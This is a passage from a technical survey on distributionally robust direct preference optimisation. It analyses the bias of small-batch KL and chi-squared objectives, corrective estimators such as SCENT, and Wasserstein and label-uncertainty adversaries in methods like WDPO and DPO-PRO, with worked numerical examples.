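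More training doesn't reduce the bias, because a million batches of 8 still average 0.23. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of several small batches before each step. If each small batch normalises its own weights, this reduces the noise but not the bias.

Researchers on recommender systems know this problem from sampled softmax, a loss that compares the right item with a random sample of the others. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* notes that with a constant sample size, training converges to a different solution from the full loss, however long it runs. *Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Kernel Based Sampling* (2017) proves that the sampled gradient is unbiased only if the samples come from the softmax distribution. The equivalent for a KL adversary is to draw examples from the worst-case distribution, but this requires computing the losses that the batch was meant to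 avoid computing. Namkoong and Duchi's algorithm draws from an approximation to that distribution, but has to store a weight for every example.

For larger batches, a second-order expansion of the logarithm gives a useful estimate of the bias:

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{\lambda}{2m}\,\chi^2(P^*,P^\circ),$$

where $P^*$ is the worst-case distribution at temperature $\lambda$. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) uses this kind of expansion to separate bias from variance in sampled softmax losses. In the example the chi-squared divergence is about 35, so the estimate for batches of 64 is 0.27, close to the true gap of 0.26. For batches of 8 it gives 2.2, which is more than the quantity being estimated, so it only works once the batch is large enough to contain some of the rare examples.

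The cap matters especially at KLDPO's lowest temperature, 0.005, where a few comparisons can have nearly all the weight in a batch of 128. The algorithm then roughly minimises the highest loss in a random batch, which spreads the weight over about the worst 1% of the data. The full-data objective at that temperature could concentrate on far fewer comparisons. Changing the batch size therefore changes the objective, even at a fixed temperature.

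### How large the batch has to be

Levy and colleagues bound the bias for three adversaries. The first may multiply any example's probability by at most $1/\alpha$. Its robust loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. The other two use the halved chi-squared divergence, one with a fixed radius $\rho$ and one with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of divergence. In the table, $B$ is the range of the losses and $\varepsilon$ is the largest bias a developer will accept. The table omits constant factors.

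| Adversary | Bias is at most about | Batch size needed |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | $B/\sqrt{\alpha m}$ | $B^2/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Chi-squared, fixed radius | $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)(\log m)/m}$ | $(1+\rho)B^2/\varepsilon^2$, times a logarithm |
| Chi-squared, penalty | $B^2/(\lambda m)$ | $B^2/(\lambda\varepsilon)$ |

With $B=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, CVaR on the worst tenth of the data needs batches of around 25,000, and a chi-squared radius of 0.1 needs about the same. A chi-squared penalty of 1 needs only about 250, so by this measure a penalty is much better suited to batches than a fixed radius is. Halving the acceptable bias doubles the batch size for the penalty and roughly quadruples it for CVaR and the fixed radius.

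These bounds cover the worst distribution of losses. For losses that take only two values, as in the example above, they can't be improved except by constants and logarithmic factors. If the losses spread out without large gaps, the bias falls in proportion to $1/m$ for every divergence set in the paper's framework, including KL sets. None of these bounds requires a convex loss, so they also hold for neural networks. The paper needs convexity only for its results on how fast training converges.

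In practice the bias did less damage than the bounds allow. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on pretrained features from ImageNet and from a mix of 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones. Almost every batch size above 10 came close to the best robust loss, except with the fixed chi-squared radius on digits. The batch estimates of the loss were too low by about as much as the theory predicted, but minimising them gave nearly the same classifiers as minimising the full objective. With the chi-squared penalty, getting within 2% of the best ImageNet loss took 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000 and 380 minutes with the full dataset.

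That is encouraging for moderate reweighting. It is weaker evidence about KL sets at low temperatures, where the weights grow exponentially with the loss. It is also weaker evidence about language models, which can fit one group of examples at another's expense in many more ways than a linear classifier can.

### Noise is a separate problem

Even with the exact weights, the gradient from a batch is noisy when a few examples have most of the weight. A common measure of this noise is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ for weights $p_i$ that sum to one. The KL weights on the four comparisons at a temperature of 1 give an effective sample size of about 2.4, so the weighted gradient is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 2.4 comparisons. In the example with rare losses, a batch of 64 with exact weights would have an effective sample size below two.

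Noise averages out over many steps but bias does not, so a remedy for one may leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Larger batches can reduce both. Levy and colleagues prove that the variance of the batch gradient falls in proportion to $1/m$ for CVaR and for the chi-squared penalty, but for a fixed chi-squared radius they construct cases where it does not fall as the batch grows. A fixed radius lets the adversary use its whole allowance even when the losses barely differ, as they do at the start of DPO training, so tiny differences within a batch can determine how it distributes the weight.

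### Correcting the bias with occasional large batches

Levy and colleagues also analyse a multilevel Monte Carlo estimator, which removes most of the bias without using a large batch at every step. Suppose the smallest batch is 8 and the largest is 1,024. Each step then works as follows:

1. Draw a level $J$ from 1 to 7. Level 1 has probability 1/2, level 2 has 1/4, and so on down to level 6 with 1/64. Level 7 also has 1/64.
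2. Draw $8\times2^J$ examples.
3. Compute the robust gradient on the first 8.
4. Compute the robust gradient on the whole batch, and subtract the average of the robust gradients on its two halves.
5. Divide this difference by the probability of $J$, and add it to the gradient from step 3.

The difference in step 4 estimates how much the expected gradient changes when the batch doubles. Dividing by the probability makes each doubling count once on average. The changes from 8 to 16, 16 to 32 and so on then add up, so the estimate has the same expected value as the gradient from a batch of 1,024, but each step uses only 64 examples on average. In the example with rare losses, this would cut the bias in the value from 0.26 to about 0.02 with the same average number of examples per step.

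This method adds noise, because one step in 64 uses all 1,024 examples and multiplies the difference by 64. For CVaR and the chi-squared penalty, Levy and colleagues prove that the noise stays small enough for the total number of gradient evaluations on convex losses to grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The proof fails for a fixed chi-squared radius, so they switch to the penalty and search over its strength, and the number of gradient evaluations then grows as $\rho/\varepsilon^3$.

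In the experiments, the estimator was slower than plain batches. With a minimum batch size of 10 and the chi-squared penalty, it never got within 2% of the best training loss on either dataset, while plain batches of 50 did on both. Widely varying batch sizes would also be awkward for language models, since developers usually choose the batch size to fill the available memory.

A simpler way to reduce the bias is to increase the batch size during training. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) does this for a portfolio problem with the same logarithmic objective, using $k$ samples at step $k$ for 500 steps. The bias shrinks as training goes on, but the last step uses 500 times as many samples as the first.

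### Collecting losses from other processors and earlier batches

Each example's weight depends on the other examples only through their losses, and each loss is a single number. So an algorithm can compute gradients on a small batch while using losses from many more examples to set the weights.

Xu and colleagues do something similar in KLDPO, which collects the losses from all the processors. They trained their Llama models on eight GPUs with an effective batch of 128, so each GPU handled at most 16 comparisons at a time. In the example with rare losses, computing the weights over 128 comparisons instead of 16 would raise the rare losses' share from 14% to 46%. This reduction in bias could matter more than the reduction in noise that Xu and colleagues report, but it happens only if the code also uses the collected losses to rescale the weights.

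Collecting losses across processors doesn't combine the losses from parts of a batch that one processor handles in turn. In the GPT-2 experiments, a single GPU processed each batch of 64 in two parts. To compute the weights over all 64, the code would have to compute the losses for both parts before any gradients, which would take extra memory or an extra pass through the model.

P-DRO instead averages $e^{\ell/\tau}$ over the last $k$ batches, with $k=5$ as the starting setting. Michel and colleagues do this because a single batch gives a biased estimate of $1/Z$, the normalising factor in the adversary's step. With a small $k$, this average tends to underestimate $Z$ when large values are rare. With batches of 8 in the example above, five batches together contain no high-loss example 67% of the time.

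A large $k$ brings in losses from older versions of the model, and the resulting error is worse at low temperatures. At P-DRO's usual temperature of 0.01, a fall of 0.02 in every loss divides the current values of $e^{\ell/\tau}$ by about 7, so the oldest batches would dominate the average and make the normaliser too large.

### Treating the normaliser as a variable

Compositional methods use a moving average in place of a fixed window. The name comes from writing the objective as one function applied to another, here the logarithm of the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. According to *Stochastic Recursive Variance Reduction for Efficient Smooth Non-Convex Compositional Optimization* (2019), the first such method with two separate time scales dates from 2017. Each step has two parts:

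$$u\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,u+\gamma\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\ell_i/\lambda},\qquad\text{then weight example } i \text{ by } \frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{u}.$$

With $\gamma=0.01$ and batches of 64, $u$ is about as accurate as an average over 200 batches, or nearly 13,000 comparisons, provided the model changes slowly. The algorithm stores one number for the whole dataset instead of one per example. It can therefore work in a single pass over the data, which is too short for a separate weight on each example to change.

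The dual form leads to nearly the same algorithm. The logarithm can be replaced by a minimum over one more variable $\nu$:

$$\lambda\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]=\min_\nu\ \lambda\Big(\mathbb E\big[e^{\ell/\lambda-\nu}\big]+\nu-1\Big).$$

The expression on the right is an average over examples, so a batch of any size gives unbiased gradients for both the model and $\nu$. The dual forms of CVaR and the chi-squared penalty have the same property. The objective with a fixed chi-squared radius is harder to optimise, and Levy and colleagues cite a report by Namkoong and Duchi that stochastic gradient steps on its dual form failed to converge in practice.

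In the KL version, the exponential can make the gradient for $\nu$ very large. Suppose $\nu$ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and the first example has a loss of 5. The gradient for $\nu$ is $1-e^5\approx-147$, so one step sends $\nu$ to 14.7, although its best value is 0.91. Every example now has almost no weight, so the model barely learns until $\nu$ comes back down. That takes about 140 steps, because the gradient for $\nu$ is now close to 1.

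Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Aware Efficient Algorithm for Compositional Entropic Risk Minimization*, replace this step with one suited to the exponential. Their algorithm, SCENT, updates $\nu$ by

$$e^{\nu}\ \leftarrow\ \frac{e^{\nu}+\alpha e^{\nu}\,e^{\ell/\lambda}}{1+\alpha e^{\nu}},$$

where $\alpha$ is now a step size. This is a weighted average of the old value of $e^\nu$ and the new observation. With $\alpha=0.1$ and the same first example, $\nu$ goes to 2.7 instead of 14.7, and three examples with a loss of 0 bring it back to 1.2.

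The other methods correspond to particular choices of $\alpha$ in this update. An infinite $\alpha$ discards the old value and gives the ordinary batch method, while $\alpha$ proportional to $e^{-\nu}$ gives a moving average with a fixed rate. Wei and colleagues prove that for convex losses SCENT's error falls as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, and they report better results than the alternatives on several tasks, including distributionally robust training.

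SCENT stores $\nu$ rather than $e^\nu$, which matters for preference data because the exponentials can overflow. In the number formats usually used to train language models, $e^{\ell/\tau}$ overflows at a temperature of 0.005 once the loss exceeds about 0.44. DPO losses start at 0.693, so a moving average of the raw exponentials would overflow on the first step.

Correcting the normaliser makes the gradient noisier. With a good estimate of $u$, a rare comparison gets an importance weight of 60 whenever it appears. If each batch of 8 were normalised separately, that weight could not exceed 8. Clipping the gradient norm, as Xu and colleagues did in their GPT-2 runs, would shrink the largest steps but bring back some of the bias.

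In *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025) accept a small, known bias to limit the weights. They replace the exponential in the dual form with a function that grows more slowly, which amounts to using a slightly different divergence. An accuracy setting $\delta$ caps every importance weight at $1/\delta$. For the rare losses with $\delta=0.001$, the minimum of the new objective is 0.89 instead of 0.91, whatever the batch size. A smaller $\delta$ is more accurate but allows larger weights, which slow training.

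This method and the plain batch method did about equally well on a linear model of California house prices with batches of 1,000, but this method usually did better with batches of 10 or 100. A $\delta$ of 0.001 worked best there.

### What the proofs cover when the loss is not convex

A language model's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the convergence rates of Levy, Wei and Gladin and their colleagues don't apply. For non-convex losses, researchers have generally proved only that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is small. The robust loss there may still be high.

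The method in the 2019 paper on compositional optimisation needs about $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples to bring the gradient below $\varepsilon$. *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) applied the compositional approach to KL penalties and non-convex losses without requiring large batches. On a dataset of about 265,000 images, its method trained more than twice as fast as the methods it was compared with. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (2022) extended the approach to a fixed KL radius, with a nearly optimal number of samples. KLDPO could therefore have kept its radius fixed and still trained on small batches.

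*A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) relaxes other conditions by allowing a loss that is non-convex for the model and an objective that is non-concave for the adversary. However, the objective must satisfy an extended Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz property, which roughly means that it can't be almost flat far from a solution. Divergence-based robust training is one of the paper's motivating applications, but it is formulated with a separate weight for every example, so the difficulty with single-pass training returns.

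*LongTails* (Tyurin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search for new convergence bounds and the proof checker Lean to verify the proofs. One bound covers Adam, the optimiser Xu and colleagues used, on smooth non-convex losses with heavy-tailed gradient noise, where very large errors are fairly common. The number of gradient computations grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ if the noise has a finite variance, and as $1/\varepsilon^5$ if only its moment of order 1.5 is finite. The bound is a natural fit for reweighted gradients, which occasionally produce very large steps. But it deals only with noise, so for KLDPO's batch gradients it could at best show convergence for the batch objective and would not remove the bias.

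The constants in such bounds can also be very large. Wei and colleagues criticise earlier analyses of compositional methods for assuming that the exponential is smooth, which hides a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the losses divided by the temperature. At KLDPO's lowest temperature, a loss range of 0.05 gives a factor of about 22,000. A preference-training run of a few thousand steps could end long before a bound with that constant guaranteed anything.

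## What can be done when the adversary may use examples that are not in the data?

KL and chi-squared adversaries need only the losses of the examples in the dataset, which training computes anyway. A Wasserstein adversary can also move probability to examples outside the dataset, with different prompts, responses or labels. The training algorithm therefore has to find the worst-case examples as well as weight them, which makes the Wasserstein set the hardest of the uncertainty sets to train against.

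### The dual form

As with KL sets, a dual form replaces the maximum over distributions with a minimum over one number, $\lambda$, which is now the price of transport. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, state it for a set centred on the empirical distribution $\hat P$:

$$\max_{P:\,W_p(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{z}\big[\ell(z;\theta)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)^p\big]\Big\}.$$

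The adversary moves each example $z_i$ to the point $z$ where the loss minus the transport cost is highest, and leaves it in place if no move would raise the loss by more than the transport cost.

Suppose the adversary can only reverse labels, and reversing a label is a move of distance 1. The four comparisons have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0. With their labels reversed, the losses would be 1.71, 1.11, 0.69 and 0.15, so only reversing the first or second label raises the loss. With $p=1$ and a radius of 0.10, the adversary reverses the label on 0.10 of the first comparison's weight of 0.25, and the expected loss rises from 0.825 to 0.976. In the dual form, the expression in braces is 1.05 at $\lambda=1$, 0.976 at $\lambda=1.51$ and 1.03 at $\lambda=2$. The lowest value equals the expected loss after the reversal, and it occurs where $\lambda$ equals the increase in the first comparison's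 loss when its label is reversed.

That inner maximum was easy because each example had only two possible positions. If the texts can change as well, each of the $n$ examples needs its own search through roughly $10^{500}$ alternatives, and the searches have to start again whenever the model changes. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) lists the cases that researchers know how to solve efficiently: the loss is a maximum of a few concave functions of the data, the loss comes from a generalised linear model, the loss becomes strongly concave once the transport cost is subtracted, or there are only finitely many possible examples. Text with a cap on its length meets the last condition, but the method for that case checks every possible example, which is impractical when there are so many.

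### Searching for the worst nearby example

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, search by gradient ascent. They fix the price $\lambda$ and give up control of the radius, much as KLDPO fixes a temperature. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw an example $z_i$ from the dataset.
2. Starting from $z_i$, take several gradient ascent steps on $\ell(z;\theta)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)^2$ to reach a new point $\hat z$.
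3. Take a descent step on the model using the gradient of the loss at $\hat z$.

The search is reliable only when the penalty $\lambda$ on moving an example is large enough. Suppose that along some direction the loss rises with a slope of 1 and curves upwards with a second derivative of 2. After a move of $\delta$, the adversary's gain is $\delta+\delta^2-\lambda\delta^2$. The best move is 0.25 at $\lambda=3$, 1 at $\lambda=1.5$, and 5 at $\lambda=1.1$. At $\lambda=1$ or below, the gain keeps increasing with distance and has no maximum. A real loss would not curve upwards for ever, but with too small a penalty the gain could have several peaks, and the search could stop at the wrong one. A large penalty keeps the moves short, so the method's guarantees cover only a small radius.

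If the loss is smooth and the transport penalty exceeds the threshold, the inner objective is strongly concave, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches quickly. Sinha and colleagues prove that the outer steps then approach a point with a small gradient at the usual $1/\sqrt T$ rate over $T$ rounds, even if the loss is not convex in the model's parameters. Stopping the inner search early adds a fixed error that doesn't build up over training. Every $\lambda$ in the dual form also gives an upper bound on the robust loss, so they can bound it at any radius. However, the bound requires the true inner maximum, and it includes a term for sampling error that they admit may be too large for security-critical uses.

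Smoothness is essential because finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common component with a kink at zero. The experiments therefore used a smooth component instead. On handwritten digits, with 15 ascent steps per image, the inner objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The trained network kept at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test images. It matched or beat other kinds of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks, but did worse against large ones. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

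Applying this to preferences raises two problems. First, tokens are discrete. Rounding the result of gradient ascent to the nearest tokens gives a real text, but that text may not have a high loss. Second, Sinha and colleagues set the transport cost of changing a label to infinity in their classification experiments. This makes sense for images, since a slightly blurred 8 is still an 8, but for preferences it rules out the change in the work-stress example. This restriction is easy to lift, at least in principle. An algorithm could run the search once with each label, assign a finite cost to the reversal, and keep the better result.

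### Replacing the search with a penalty

If the adversary can move examples only a short distance, the search may be unnecessary. Over a short move, the loss rises by about the distance times the size of its gradient with respect to the example. (This gradient is different from the one used to train the model, which is taken with respect to the parameters.)

Suppose the gradients for four examples have norms of 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, and the radius is 0.1 with $p=2$. The adversary can choose distances $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_4$ whose squares average at most 0.01. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it raises the average loss most when each distance is proportional to the corresponding norm, which gives distances of 0.04, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.16. The average loss then rises by 0.125, which is the radius times the root mean square of the norms, 1.25.

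For $p=2$, the robust loss is therefore approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i;\theta)+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\big\|^2}.$$

This expression uses only examples from the dataset. Gao and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes exact in the limit, under three main conditions. The examples must be able to take any value in a continuous space. The gradient of the loss with respect to the example must not change too abruptly. And the radius must shrink to zero as the dataset grows. For a loss with bounded curvature, the error is of order $\rho^2$, as Kuhn and colleagues also derive.

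Xu and colleagues base their Wasserstein algorithm on a later version of this theorem, in which the radius $\rho$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the error of order $\rho^2$ becomes one of order $1/n$.

A radius that shrinks as the dataset grows suits an uncertainty set meant to cover sampling error, since a larger dataset represents its source more accurately, but it works poorly for preference shift. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and a radius of 0.1, and the future users' distribution is 0.1 away from the labellers'. Those users are just inside the set. With a million comparisons from the same labellers, the radius would be 0.01 and the users would be well outside the set, although neither group had changed. With enough data, the objective becomes ordinary DPO.

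### What goes wrong at a fixed radius

Keeping the radius fixed avoids this problem but loses the guarantee, because the error no longer shrinks. The DPO loss shows how large the error can be. This loss is $-\log\sigma(t)$, where the margin $t$ is $\beta$ times the shift in log-odds towards the preferred response. A comparison with a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.05. Suppose this is the only comparison, and each unit by which the adversary changes its margin counts as a distance of 1. The table compares the rise in loss that the penalty predicts with the largest rise the adversary can achieve, calculated from the dual form.

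| Radius | Rise predicted by the penalty | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0047 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 3.00 |

The penalty is accurate at a radius of 0.1, about half the true value at 1, and less than a tenth of it at 6. The radius of 6 in the last row is the relevant one for preference shift, because reversing the label on this comparison has the same effect as changing its margin from 3 to $-3$. The slope of the loss at a margin of 3 is only 0.047, so a confidently ranked pair adds little to the penalty, even though reversing the preference on such a pair would raise the loss the most.

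Gao and colleagues also have a bound that works at any radius. If the loss never rises by more than $L$ per unit of distance, then for $p=1$ the robust loss is at most the average loss plus $\rho L$. This is useful for the log-linear models in Xu and colleagues' theory, where a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of known features, apart from a constant that cancels between the two responses. Suppose the reference model is log-linear too, with parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, and the distance between two comparisons with the same label is the distance between their differences in features. The slope of the DPO loss is then at most $\beta\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|$, so the bound is

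$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i;\theta)+\rho\,\beta\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|.$$

The robust part is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a large neural network, $L$ would be the steepest slope over every possible text, which is much harder to calculate and probably far too large to give a useful bound.

### WDPO, from theorem to code

In the pseudocode for WDPO, Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein algorithm, each step adds the gradient penalty, multiplied by a coefficient $\rho_o$, to the DPO loss and then takes a descent step on the total. They tune $\rho_o$ rather than deriving it from a radius, so it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Sahu and Wells also use a gradient penalty for their Wasserstein set.

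The code differs from the theorem in several ways, starting with the gradient. The theorem requires examples that vary continuously, but a text reaches the model as a list of integers, one per token, and a loss has no gradient with respect to an integer. The model first replaces each integer with a vector called its embedding, and WDPO takes the gradient with respect to these vectors.

The penalty doesn't cover label reversals, because the label has no embedding. They would be easy to add, since reversing a label changes the loss by exactly the margin, which the algorithm has already computed. The penalty also covers the choice of words in the responses only partly. Each response token enters the loss once as context for the tokens after it and once as a target whose probability the model computes. Changing its embedding alters the context but not the target. The gradient therefore measures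 how much the probabilities of the same words would change if the preceding text were slightly distorted.

The true gradient of the loss with respect to the text also depends on the reference model, which reads the same text. At the start of training, the trained and reference models are identical, so the loss is $\log 2$ on every possible text and this gradient is zero. If the code perturbs only the trained model's embeddings and keeps the reference probabilities fixed, as common DPO software would, the gradient it computes is generally not zero. The penalty then affects training from the first step, even though a Wasserstein adversary would have nothing to gain at that point.

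### The square root

The theorem's penalty is the square root of the average squared norm over the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over only the few examples on each GPU made the penalty noisy and unstable. This estimate is also biased, for the same reason as the estimate of the logarithm in the KL objective. With norms of 0.5, 1, 1 and 2 and one example per GPU, the average of the separate square roots is 1.125, but the correct value is 1.25.

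They therefore drop the square root and give each example its own penalty:

$$\ell(z_i;\theta)+\rho_o\,\big\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\big\|^2.$$

This removes the bias, because an average of squares over small batches has the right expected value. They justify the change with the inequality $\sqrt x\le x$, which, as they state, holds only for $x\ge1$. Here $x$ is the average squared norm, so the inequality makes the new penalty an upper bound on the old one only when that average is at least 1. With $\rho_o=1$, the table shows both penalties for a batch in which every example has the same norm. The last column compares how strongly the two penalties push the model to reduce the norm.

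| Gradient norm | With the square root | Without it | Push without the root, relative to with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

When the norm is 3, the new penalty is three times the original, so it is still an upper bound. When the norm is 0.1, the new penalty is a tenth of the original, so minimising it doesn't control the original.

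The DPO parameter $\beta$ makes gradient norms below 1 more likely. The loss's gradient norm is $\beta(1-e^{-\ell})$ times that of the log-odds. With $\beta=0.01$, as in the Llama runs, and a loss of $\log 2$, the log-odds would need a gradient norm of 200 for the loss to have a norm of 1. Whether the norm is that large depends on the scale of the embeddings. Making the embeddings ten times as large and having later layers divide them by ten would leave the model's outputs unchanged, but the gradient norm would be a tenth as large and WDPO's penalty a hundredth as large. The threshold of 1 therefore has no natural meaning for a language model.

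A better justification for the squared penalty doesn't depend on the size of $x$. Suppose the adversary maximises the loss minus $\lambda$ times the squared distance it moves an example, as in Sinha and colleagues' method. If the loss rises linearly with slope $g$, the adversary's best move is a distance of $g/(2\lambda)$, which raises its objective by $g^2/(4\lambda)$. This is WDPO's penalty with $\rho_o=1/(4\lambda)$. On this interpretation, WDPO fixes $\lambda$ and lets the radius vary during training, just as KLDPO does with its temperature. The adversary moves each example by $2\rho_o$ times that example's gradient norm.

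This also lets a developer check whether the moves are short enough for the approximation to hold. Xu and colleagues used $\rho_o$ between 50 and 100 for GPT-2 and between 0.005 and 0.01 for the Llama models. For an example with a gradient norm of 0.2, a $\rho_o$ of 50 implies a move of 20 units and a penalty of 2.0, nearly three times the loss at the start of training. A $\rho_o$ of 0.005 implies a move of 0.002 and a penalty of 0.0002. The gradient norms may differ greatly between GPT-2 and the Llama models, which could explain part of the 10,000-fold difference in the settings. A developer can't tell from $\rho_o$ alone whether the adversary is too strong for the approximation or too weak to matter, but logging the gradient norms during training would help.

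### The cost of a second gradient

WDPO calculates its penalty from a gradient with respect to the embeddings. Training then has to differentiate that penalty with respect to the model's parameters, which requires second derivatives. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation. They tested WDPO on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters but, citing limited computing resources, report only KLDPO at 8 billion.

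The penalty may also make the training problem harder in theory. Kuhn and colleagues note that gradient penalties can turn a convex problem into a non-convex one, and suggest using the worst-case loss as a convex substitute for the penalty. WDPO does the reverse, using the penalty in place of the worst-case loss. Xu and colleagues' bound on the parameter estimation error for log-linear models relies on the exact robust loss being strongly convex, so it doesn't automatically apply to the penalised loss that WDPO minimises.

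### Closeness in embedding space and changes in preference

Even an exact solution would protect only against shifts that are small under the chosen distance. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the ground distance defines which shifts count as plausible, and that these methods fail when the radius or the distance is poorly calibrated. WDPO effectively uses the Euclidean distance between token embeddings, which makes gradients available, but there is little reason to expect this distance to track human preferences.

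In the work-stress example, the distance between the texts is zero. Only the label differs, and WDPO's penalty omits labels. The distance can also be large when preferences barely change. For example, rewording a 500-word response could move nearly every embedding a long way, yet most readers might like the new version just as much. By contrast, changing "you should talk to your manager" to "you shouldn't talk to your manager" affects a token or two and could reverse everyone's preference.

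WDPO could still help indirectly. For a log-linear model, with distance measured between differences in features, the gradient norm is $(1-e^{-\ell})\,\beta\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|$. Reducing it tends to keep the model near its reference and its margins small, and a model with small margins loses less when a preference is reversed. The same may be roughly true of neural networks. But a larger $\beta$ or a shorter training run also keeps a model near its reference, without extra computation. If WDPO scores better than DPO after a preference shift, a comparison with those simpler methods is needed to show that the Wasserstein set contributed to the improvement.

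### An adversary that can be sampled

Sinkhorn-regularised sets offer a way to reach new examples without a search for a single worst point. As in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the transport cost includes a charge for concentrated transport plans, with a strength $\varepsilon$. For a fixed price $\lambda$, the objective becomes

$$\frac{\lambda\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\mathbb E_{z\sim Q_i}\Big[e^{\ell(z;\theta)/(\lambda\varepsilon)}\Big].$$

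Here $Q_i$ is a probability distribution over possible examples around $z_i$, with distant ones less likely. In Wang (2025), *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, $Q_i$ is Gaussian with variance $\varepsilon$. The expression applies the earlier KL formula to each $Q_i$ separately, with a temperature of $\lambda\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the soft maximum over $Q_i$ becomes the hard maximum in the Wasserstein dual form.

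Wang samples from the worst-case distribution with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with random noise added at every step. This requires a log-Sobolev inequality, which is a weaker condition than the strongly concave inner objective that the method of Sinha and colleagues needs. Sampling can still become very slow when the distribution has several peaks far apart. Exact sampling is intractable, so the gradients are biased. Wang proves that a version with separate inner sampling runs needs about $1/\varrho^6$ gradient evaluations to bring the gradient below $\varrho$. A version that updates the samples and the model together needs about $1/\varrho^4$ iterations, under an idealised assumption about the number of samples.

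Langevin steps have the same trouble with tokens as any other gradient method. But the objective above needs only samples from $Q_i$ and their losses, so it requires no gradient with respect to text, and Wang and colleagues allow the cloud to be discrete. For preference data, a language model could propose rewordings of the prompt and alternative responses, and the algorithm could reverse some labels at random. Suppose the samples for the comparison with loss 0.2 are the original, two rewordings with losses of 0.3 and 0.5, and the reversed label with a loss of 1.7. At $\lambda\varepsilon=0.5$ their weights are 4%, 5%, 8% and 83%, respectively, and the comparison contributes 1.10 to the objective instead of 0.2.

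This proposal is untested. Wang and colleagues' experiments cover stock orders, investment portfolios and image classification. A large cloud would need a lot of computation, since the model has to compute a loss for every variation, while a small one brings back the bias of small batches. The reworded texts would also need labels, and keeping the original label assumes that the rewording doesn't change people's preferences.

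*Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) presents the choice of $Q_i$ as an advantage over Wasserstein sets, since it controls where the worst-case distribution can put its weight. If $Q_i$ reverses one label in a thousand, four draws will nearly always miss the change in the work-stress example. If it reverses half of them, the adversary can treat almost every preference as unreliable. A developer has to make the same judgement about future users to set this rate as to set a ground distance, but can at least read a sample of the variations and ask people whether they are plausible.

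## Can the adversary be limited so that its best move is easy to compute?

A Wasserstein adversary is hard to train against because it can rewrite the prompts and responses, and no algorithm can search all possible texts. Several recent methods keep the text of each comparison fixed and let the adversary change only the label, or only the reward, so a short formula gives its best move.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that labels need the most protection. Developers choose the prompts and generate the responses, so collecting more data reduces the uncertainty about both. More data doesn't stop labellers from disagreeing, making mistakes or changing their minds. This argument is reasonable for training data, but users choose the prompts once the model is in use.

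### A formula for uncertain labels

Their method, DPO-PRO, replaces the single label with a probability $q$ that people prefer the first response. The adversary can change $q$ to any $p$ within a chi-squared divergence of $\rho$. With only two outcomes, the divergence is $(p-q)^2/(q(1-q))$, so $p$ can go as far as

$$q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The expected loss is linear in $p$, so the worst case is always at one end of this range. It is the upper end if the label favouring the first response has the higher loss, and the lower end otherwise. For $q=0.8$ and $\rho=0.1$, the square root is about 0.13, so the worst case is 0.93 or 0.67.

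Suppose the model gives the first response a 95% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.05 if the label favours the first response and 3.00 if it favours the second, so the adversary picks 0.67 as the probability that the label favours the first. The expected loss on this pair rises from 0.64 to 1.01.

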